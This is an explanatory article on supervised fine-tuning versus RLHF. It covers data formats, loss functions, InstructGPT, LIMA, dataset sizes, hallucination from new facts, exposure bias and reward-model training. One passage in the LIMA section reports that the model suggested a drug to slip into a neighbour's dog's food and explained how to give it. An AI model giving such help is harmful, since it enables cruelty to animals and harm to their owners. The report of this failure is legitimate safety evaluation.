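# Supervised fine-tuning on gold-standard examples versus preference-based RLHF: what data each needs and when each is feasible

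## What are supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and what data does each read?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to change how a language model answers after its initial training on large amounts of text. In SFT, developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them. In RLHF, people compare answers that a model has produced, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Classical RLHF needs these comparisons in addition to the good answers used in SFT, and its training process is considerably more complex.

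Both methods start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a stretch of text, a base model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates a passage by picking a token, appending it and repeating. This training doesn't favor helpful text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model given a customer's complaint might well continue with a second complaint, since web pages full of complaints are common.

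The text a user gives the model is the prompt, and the text the model returns is the answer (technical papers also say "completion" or "response"). The model could return an enormous number of answers to any prompt, some far more probable than others. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers, and RLHF Book's *Definitions* uses the standard notation π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. All the training methods below adjust these probabilities, which sum to one for each prompt, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely.

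### One complaint, three records

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer its customers, and one customer has written, "My kettle stopped working after two days. Can I get help?" The shop can put this message into a training file in three forms.

| Record | What it contains | Where developers use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | The complaint, with one reply: "I'm sorry the kettle failed so soon. You can have a refund or a replacement. If you send me the order number, I'll arrange it today." | SFT |
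| Preference pair | The complaint, with the reply above marked "chosen" and another marked "rejected": "Refund or replacement available. Provide order number." | Fitting a reward model, or DPO (both explained below) |
| Bare prompt | The complaint alone | The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF |

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library TRL, calls these three kinds of record "prompt-completion", "preference" and "prompt-only", and lists which format each of the library's training programs accepts. The same page has a table of possible conversions. Deleting the rejected answer turns a preference pair into a demonstration, and deleting every answer turns either record into a bare prompt. A demonstration can't be converted into a preference pair unless someone supplies a second answer. An organisation with preference pairs can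 therefore use them for SFT too, but one with only demonstrations can't yet fit a reward model.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses the same kind of loss as the original training on text. (A loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.) Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two approaches, write it in the following form, where the average runs over all demonstrations (x, y) in the dataset:

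SFT loss = − average of log π(y | x)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the demonstrated answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The kettle reply, for example, begins "I'm sorry". If the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.5 after "I'm", that token adds −log 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds about 0.11.

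Developers usually count only the answer's tokens towards the loss, a practice called prompt masking. The model takes the customer's complaint as input but isn't trained to write complaints. The masked share can be large. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a published Amazon recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model, used an SFT dataset of 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion counted towards the loss. The rest were system instructions, users' messages and the output of software tools.

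The formula takes one answer per prompt, and training on it always raises that answer's probability. It has no term for an answer to avoid, so if the shop added its curt reply to the demonstration file, perhaps to show the model what not to do, training would make curt replies more likely. SFT treats every answer in its dataset as one to imitate, whether or not anybody checked it. Jiang and colleagues relate SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a machine copies an expert's actions without a reward signal.

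### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT is the usual reference for the classical three-stage RLHF pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to produce the human data.

The first step in the pipeline is SFT. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on about 13,000 prompts paired with demonstrations.

The next step is to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The researchers had their models, mostly the SFT versions, generate several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked between four and nine of them at a time. Ranking produced many preference pairs from one reading, since four ranked answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. This dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The researchers started the reward model from the SFT model, replaced its output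 layer with one that produces a number, and trained it to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones.

In the reinforcement learning stage, which used 31,000 prompts, the policy trains on its own answers. A program draws a prompt, the policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the objective in a form equivalent to this:

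maximise: average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage started, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model. For a single answer, the penalty is β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). If an answer is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty lowers its reward by about 2.3β.

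The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on answers from earlier models, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike those answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that letting the policy drift further from its starting point raised its reward but made its text less natural. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty also preserves variety, since a policy without it can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

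The paper by Rafailov and colleagues also introduced the best-known shortcut. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. For each pair it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model, and its loss is

DPO loss = − log σ( β × [ log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] )

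where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. "Preference fine-tuning" is the general name for methods that learn from better-and-worse judgements, RLHF and DPO included.

### Where the comparison comes from

Preference learning with deep neural networks began outside language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but not necessarily demonstrate, such as controlling a simulated robot with a very non-human body. People watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it for summaries, starting from a model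 already fine-tuned on human-written ones. InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in 2022, and its evaluation still shapes how people discuss the two methods. Contractors liked the RLHF model's answers best, followed by those from the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and plain GPT-3.

### Common misreadings

The label "rejected" means only that the other answer was better by the labellers' criteria, not that the rejected answer is bad. The shop's curt reply is accurate and offers the customer the same remedy, but it is less pleasant to receive. OpenAI's *Direct Preference Optimization*, a guide for developers, describes the non-preferred answer as "suboptimal" and gives a sample pair about the weather in San Francisco. The preferred answer includes the day's high and low temperatures, while the non-preferred one states only that it is not particularly cold. (Elsewhere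 the same page asks for a "correct and incorrect" response, a looser description that probably adds to the confusion.) In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a customer asks when a gadget will arrive, and the non-preferred reply only asks for the order number.

Two attempts by the same model are often enough to make a preference pair, provided a reviewer can tell which is better, so nobody has to look for terrible answers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes that the preferred answer can still get a fact wrong, because it only had to be better than the other one. A script can convert preference pairs into demonstrations in seconds, but somebody should check that the chosen answers are good enough to imitate.

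The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts and a reward model, but no new human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues describe their dataset for this stage as "without any human labels". For the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, ignored its preference labels during training, and used an existing open reward model to score all the policy's outputs. They commissioned no annotation of their own, though the reward model had been trained on preference judgements that others gathered earlier.

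The choice of prompts still mattered a lot in that project. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably worsened the model's coding and instruction following. Prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, covered more varied tasks, but the answers to them were hard for the reward model to score reliably, and the model's scientific reasoning got worse. A prompt alone is easy to collect, but it is useful only if the reward model can judge the answers to it.

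The claim that this stage needs no new labels holds only for a single pass. As the policy changes, its answers start to differ from those the reward model learned from, and developers may want people to compare some of the new ones. Ziegler and colleagues tested two versions of the training. One collected comparisons throughout and retrained the reward model 19 times, while the other used only comparisons of the original model's outputs. For summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with continued collection 71% of the time, but the two versions did about equally well at continuing a story in a given style. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that production systems rarely run the pipeline just once, and that teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

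SFT and RLHF are usually used in sequence, although the phrase "SFT versus RLHF" suggests that they are rivals. The InstructGPT researchers compared an SFT model with an RLHF model that they had made by training the SFT model further. Rafailov and colleagues write that RLHF "typically begins" with SFT, and Lambert says that modern RLHF-trained models always do. For DPO, OpenAI also recommends starting with SFT on some of the preferred answers, then running DPO on the pairs.

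SFT usually comes before RLHF for practical reasons, and Raschka is explicit that the mathematics does not require this order. A model that has been through SFT already follows the conversational format, so reviewers don't have to spend comparisons on elementary failures, and its answers are plausible enough for them to find meaningful differences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a model that began learning to use a search tool without SFT. It produced only malformed queries, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After SFT, the same reward began to work because the model could produce queries worth grading. That reward came from a program and not from a model of human preferences, but RLHF faces the same difficulty because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of answer that the policy sometimes gives. There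 are exceptions, such as the summarisation experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, which started from the pretrained model with no SFT stage.

Recent pipelines are longer, but SFT still tends to come first. Rufus-Air is trained in eight stages, starting with SFT on about nine million examples, followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning on skills such as mathematics, coding and web search, and ending with RLHF. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

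Classical RLHF therefore needs demonstrations as well as comparisons and prompts. Many teams can avoid collecting some of this data by starting from an instruct model, whose publisher has already done the general SFT and often some preference fine-tuning. They then usually have to decide whether further SFT on their own examples is enough, or whether comparisons would improve the model enough to justify the cost of collecting them.

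## How many gold-standard examples are enough, and what makes one good?

Roughly 50 to 1,000 well-chosen demonstrations are often enough to change a model's tone, format or stance. Teaching it a task it does badly, such as fixing bugs in software projects, can take tens of thousands. Quality matters whether the dataset is small or large, because SFT trains the model to imitate bad answers as well as good ones.

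"Gold standard" is a stricter label than "chosen", which only means that a response was preferred to the rejected one. A reviewer who approves a demonstration has to decide that the model should write exactly like it, including the greeting, length and facts.

The file needs a consistent style. If half of the shop's replies open with an apology and half go straight to the remedy, the model with the lowest loss does each about half the time. The prompts also need to resemble what customers will send, because examples about broken kettles offer little guidance on missing parcels. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the SFT loss doesn't help a model find a wanted behaviour that the demonstrations never include.

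### Where the answers come from

An organisation can pay people to write the answers. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, first tried training GPT-3 on samples that one of them had written. The model's output was substandard, about as good as the samples, so they hired a professional writer. They gave the writer guidelines requiring correct, concise answers with no anecdotes, first person or contractions, along with an outline of the position to take on sensitive questions. Guidelines like these help several writers keep a consistent style.

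Existing records are cheaper than newly written examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, suggests using historical, expert or logged data that is as close as possible to what the application will handle. The shop's old emails would have good coverage, since real customers wrote the prompts. They would probably be less consistent, because different staff wrote the replies, some in a hurry. Somebody has to read the replies before they go into the training file.

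Public forums offer a third supply, with readers' votes as a rough quality filter. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, took 750 of their 1,000 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10. They then dropped any that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. Votes were less useful on Reddit, where witty or sarcastic comments often beat serious ones, so the researchers picked those examples by hand. (Stronger models can also write demonstrations, a subject for a later section.)

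### Eighty examples

The dataset Solaiman and Dennison built with their hired writer had only 80 questions, each with an answer of 40 to 340 words. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), gives the file size as about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes of training data for GPT-3. The researchers wanted GPT-3 to respond to sensitive subjects according to a chosen set of values, based largely on human rights law.

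The researchers picked eight categories, including health, relationships and terrorism, and described the behaviour they wanted in each. Seventy of the 80 prompts were on broad topics such as history and science. The other ten covered categories where the model had done badly in early tests. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. As a control, they trained other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect.

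Three people then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had produced it. The models trained on the 80 examples scored significantly higher than both the base models and the controls, and the effect grew with model size. The average rating rose from 3.04 to 4.23 for relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. On most standard tests of ability, the largest fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of its base model.

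To find the smallest workable number, Solaiman and Dennison also trained the largest model on increasing numbers of samples and tracked its punctuation, the length of its answers and whether it answered the question at all. Most of these measures levelled off at around 60 samples. But they measure form, so the result doesn't establish a minimum for teaching a skill.

OpenAI's later advice to customers is in the same range. Its fine-tuning service accepts a file with as few as 10 examples, and OpenAI reports improvements from 50 to 100. It recommends starting with 50 and testing the result on examples held back from training. If 50 have no effect, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more. (The company is now winding the service down and has closed it to new users, but the advice applies equally to open models.)

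### LIMA and its thousand examples

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", tested how well a small dataset could train a general-purpose assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference data. Of these demonstrations, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in a uniform tone and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

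LIMA and five other models then answered 300 new prompts, and crowd workers compared the answers. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%. This was a strong result for 1,000 examples in 2023, but it doesn't show that SFT beats RLHF. The figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and DaVinci003 came from a different base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

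The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner. Zhou and colleagues trained the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations, and the workers tended to prefer LIMA. To find out why, the researchers ran smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, using ChatGPT to grade helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- **Quality.** Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones.
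- **Diversity.** Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge.
- **Quantity.** Up to 16 times as many examples from the same filtered source made no clear difference.

A few examples of a missing type could still help a great deal. LIMA's original 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test dialogues. After retraining with 30 added dialogues, it failed on one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with unusual formatting requirements, such as a product page with set headings, similarly improved its handling of other structured documents. The shop should probably spend its next hour writing examples for a type of request it has missed, rather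 than another reply about kettles.

LIMA was weak on safety, and only 13 of its training examples contained a full or partial refusal of a harmful request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six out of ten when the user had malicious intent, and it did worse when the user only implied that intent. When a user annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog planned to slip something into its food, LIMA suggested a drug and explained how to give it. The 13 refusals taught the model to refuse some openly malicious requests, but they covered very few of the ways people might disguise one.

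### Does fine-tuning only teach style?

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining (the initial training on text), and that alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on files of 100 to 10,000 examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law:

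accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, doubling the file would multiply accuracy by about 1.19, and a file ten times as large would multiply it by about 1.78. More examples keep helping, but each further gain costs more than the last. (The law can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

They also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

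Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues casts doubt on how LIMA was scored. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions, using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's chatty, usually wrong answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's answers 0.24% of the time. Most of LIMA's test prompts weren't mathematics, so this doesn't overturn its result, but a preference for one model's answers is weak evidence that the model has learned a skill.

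Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) have since partly defended the hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argue that its terms were too vague to test, and restate it as a claim about information. They ask how short a program can be and still bring a pretrained model up to a given score, counting any examples or extra weights in the program towards its length. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, although none of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% unaided. The shortest programs mostly used a prompt containing a few examples, while somewhat longer ones fine-tuned the model on a small dataset.

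They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the hypothesis shouldn't extend to getting the best possible score from a few examples. A program of about 151 kilobytes took the same model to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that, so going further might take far more information. This seems fair, but the practical advice from 2024 still mostly holds. A few examples can bring out an ability that the model already has from pretraining, but an organisation that needs the last ten points of accuracy should expect to keep collecting examples.

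Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that models that had already been post-trained needed very little further information to reach their best scores on mathematics and instruction following, both of which the post-training had covered. This is a reason for the shop to start from an instruct model and save its own examples for what is particular to its business.

### When a thousand is too few

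In recent results, the number of examples needed varies too much by task to give a general rule. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which as few as 10 reasoning examples were enough in extreme settings. It concludes that the examples' structure and quality matter more than their number.

Coding agents, which work through a software problem over many steps, benefit from far more examples. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of problems the model resolved rose from 6.2% with no demonstrations to 57.8% with 60,000, and the gains began to slow only after about 48,000. Each demonstration is a whole working session, so the dataset contains much more text than one might expect from the count.

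Progress can also come suddenly. *PhysFieldBench* (2026), which tests whether models that take both images and text can understand physical fields, reports that a model trained on 900 examples scored 4.06, which is close to useless. With 2,250 examples the score was 45.90, and doubling the number to 4,500 added only 1.75 points. A team following OpenAI's advice to rethink after 50 fruitless examples would have given up long before the jump. That advice is better suited to teaching tone and format, where early examples should have a visible effect, than to teaching a new skill.

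The last doubling raised the score on the kinds of task in the training file from 52.59 to 58.15, but lowered the score on other kinds of task from 25.83 to 16.17. An organisation can check for both effects by training on a quarter, a half and all of its examples, and including some requests that the file doesn't cover when it tests each model.

### Repeating examples instead of adding them

A team with few examples can train the model on them more than once. LIMA, for instance, was trained for 15 epochs, or full passes through its examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from repeating demonstrations that contain long written-out reasoning. With the number of training updates held fixed, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on hard science and mathematics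 tests after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200.

Part of the explanation is that models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their responses before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. A response cut off during reasoning has no final answer. The researchers describe the full cause as an open problem.

Ordinary business tasks seem to behave differently. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of the AI company Baseten trained models on four customers' datasets. After about two epochs, the loss on held-back examples started to rise, the quality of the answers stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the loss in every experiment. The shop's replies look more like these datasets than like competition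 mathematics, so two epochs is a sensible place to start, with more only if results on held-back requests keep improving.

### Copied mistakes

The SFT loss doesn't weight errors by how much they matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists this as one reason why imitating people's text isn't the same as producing text that people rate highly. Suppose a demonstration says that customers have 30 days to return a kettle, and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.5. That token adds as much to the loss as "sorry" would at the same probability. If the true limit is 14 days, training still pushes the model towards "30" as strongly as it would towards "sorry".

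Long reasoning is an exception. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on model-written solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 37.3% for the model trained on correct solutions. The researchers suggest that the failed solutions came from harder problems and still contained useful reasoning. The shop's demonstrations consist almost entirely of the final answer, so wrong ones wouldn't have this benefit.

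### Facts the model doesn't know

An accurate demonstration can still teach a model a bad habit. If an expert's answer contains a fact the model never learned in pretraining, SFT trains the model to state something it has no basis for, and the model may then do the same on other prompts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first asked Google's PaLM 2 each question many times, using ten different sets of sample questions as prompts. If the model never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on other questions.

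The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they did learn them, they began to get more of the test questions wrong. A simple equation fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the fraction of the whole file that consists of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the file is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%.

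Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. With training stopped early, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions whose answers it had known best before fine-tuning, but after 50 epochs it correctly answered 55.8% of them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from other research, in which newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

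Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early made the unknown examples almost harmless, since the model hadn't yet learned most of them. Removing those examples from the file also avoided the problem, without lowering accuracy. Stopping early conflicts with the advice to repeat a small file many times, so heavy repetition looks risky for demonstrations full of facts. But removing every difficult fact would be a mistake, because the best results came from training on facts that the model only sometimes got right.

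The shop does need its model to state facts that no base model knows, such as its own returns policy, but it can put these in the prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues took a model already trained to reason in steps and compared fine-tuning it on 100 recent news events with supplying the relevant event in the prompt. Fine-tuning gave 81% accuracy on direct questions and 55% on questions that needed a further step, while prompting gave 86% and 71%. The demonstrations can then show the model how to use the policy in its prompt, so the shop doesn't have to retrain the model when the policy changes.

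### Drift

During SFT, the model predicts each token of an answer from the demonstrator's previous tokens, but in use it predicts from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word can lead to text unlike anything in the demonstrations, where the model is more likely to make another mistake.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) borrows a result from research on behaviour cloning. If a model makes an average error of ε per token when it continues the expert's text, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. With an error of 0.01 and an answer of 100 tokens, the total ranges from 1, if mistakes don't affect what follows, to 100, if they compound as badly as possible.

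They measured this in a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that errors grew almost with the square of the text's length. When the model always picked the most probable token, drift added about 61% to the errors it would otherwise have made. With random sampling, the increase was about 39%. Other researchers had questioned whether the effect matters much in practice, and a 117-million-parameter model is a poor guide to the size of the problem today. But the mismatch remains, and *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), still describes it as the structural weakness of training on text from outside the model, especially where an answer depends on recovering from an earlier mistake.

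Errors have more room to build up in a long conversation or coding session than in a two-sentence reply about a kettle. Careful demonstrators rarely make the mistakes the model would need to recover from, so more polished examples won't show it how to recover. Somebody has to judge what the model writes on its own.

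## What does it take to collect preferences and train a reward model?

Training a useful reward model takes at least a few thousand comparisons, and the two best-documented commercial projects used hundreds of thousands or more. The answers people compare should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so people have to collect new comparisons whenever the model changes much.

### From comparisons to scores

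A preference pair records which answer won, but the reinforcement learning stage needs a number for each single answer. Developers get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

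Here σ is the logistic function that also appears in the DPO loss, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). To fit the reward model, developers adjust its weights to minimise

reward-model loss = − average of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose the reward model gives the shop's friendly reply about the kettle a score of 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the friendly reply is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the labeller prefers the curt reply, the loss is −log 0.18, about 1.70, and training raises the curt reply's score relative to the friendly one's. A model that scores both replies equally has a loss of 0.69 either way.

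Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction and the same loss, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an added constant (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*). The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. If a reply about a kettle scores 2.0 and a reply about a missing parcel scores 1.0, the scores don't show that the first reply is better, and no score by itself means "good enough to send". Ouyang and colleagues gave their scores a reference point by shifting them so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

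A labeller who ranks K answers to one prompt produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each answer appears in K − 1 of them, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 pairs from 36 different prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step, which also reduced computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

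### InstructGPT's three datasets

InstructGPT's training data, as Ouyang and colleagues break it down, came partly from the contractors and partly from customers using OpenAI's models:

| Stage | Prompts | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | What people added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
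| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Each prompt's ranking gave six to 36 pairs, for a total of between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The researchers held back another 17,887 ranked prompts for validation.

The contractors had to write most of the early prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3. Once a first instruction-following model was available, customers supplied the prompts by using it. The shop is in an easier position, since its customers already write to it every day.

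OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements. They then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Pairs of these contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. A second group, which hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made people more consistent with each other.

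The reward model was 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of the contractors whose labels it was trained on. To test it on other contractors, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy fell to 69.6%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's preferences nearly as well as another contractor did.

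### What disagreement costs

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many extra labels this noise demands. Assume that each pair has one right label and that every labeller finds it with the same probability q. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If labellers agree 72.6% of the time, the probability q that a label is correct is about 0.84, so about one label in six is wrong. These errors multiply the number of labels needed to detect a weak tendency, such as a slight preference for replies that apologise, by 1/(2q − 1)². That factor is about 2.2 here and would be 5 if labellers agreed only 60% of the time. These figures are only a guide because some real pairs are harder to judge than others.

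If three people labeled each pair and the majority decided, the share of correct labels would rise from 84% to about 93%, at three times the cost. Ouyang and colleagues mostly had one contractor label each comparison to save money.

Random errors in the labels also distort the reward model by pulling its learned parameters towards zero, as Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) show in *Less is More*. If every label were a coin flip, the model could do no better than give all answers the same score. The researchers partly avoided this problem by keeping only pairs in which one answer was clearly better according to both an existing reward model and a small model trained with DPO. Training on the best 10% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, gave results 3 to 8 percentage points higher on a chat benchmark than training on the whole set. This reduced the computing needed but not the labelling,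 since the full set already had labels.

Reviewers can disagree without anyone making an error. If they split evenly over two replies, they may all be guessing, half of them may firmly prefer each reply, or nobody may care and the form may have forced a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single forced-choice labels can't distinguish these cases, however many an organisation collects. The organisation can distinguish them by showing the same pair to the same person twice, which reveals lasting differences of opinion, and by adding a "no preference" button, which reveals ties. About 26% of the judgements were ties in MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025) that has 10,461 pairs with four human judgements each.

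The shop could have each reviewer judge 50 of the same pairs again two weeks later. If reviewers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, they are mostly guessing. If they stick to their own answers but disagree with their colleagues, the shop has to decide what it wants before collecting more preferences.

### Llama 2 and the move from writing to comparing

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of open models, describes a much larger programme. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and then gathered 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

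The team collected pairs instead of longer rankings to cover more prompts. An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. The reward model for helpfulness predicted the choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible. Its average accuracy was 63.2%, which looks poor, but the researchers argue that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the chat model.

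They used these grades in the loss as well, subtracting a margin m from the difference in scores:

− log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

The margin was larger when the preference was clearer. With m = 1, the kettle scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20, so training pushes them further apart. Meta also trained a second reward model for safety, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request can be the least safe one.

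At the start of the project, many of the researchers preferred demonstrations, which carry more information per example. They changed their minds after comparing 180 human-written answers with samples from their SFT model and finding the samples often just as good. They give further reasons for the change:

- People write with very different skill, and SFT teaches the model the worst of their answers along with the best.
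- A model that imitates people can't write better than the best of them.
- People can judge writing that they couldn't have produced, much as someone who can't paint can still criticise a painting.

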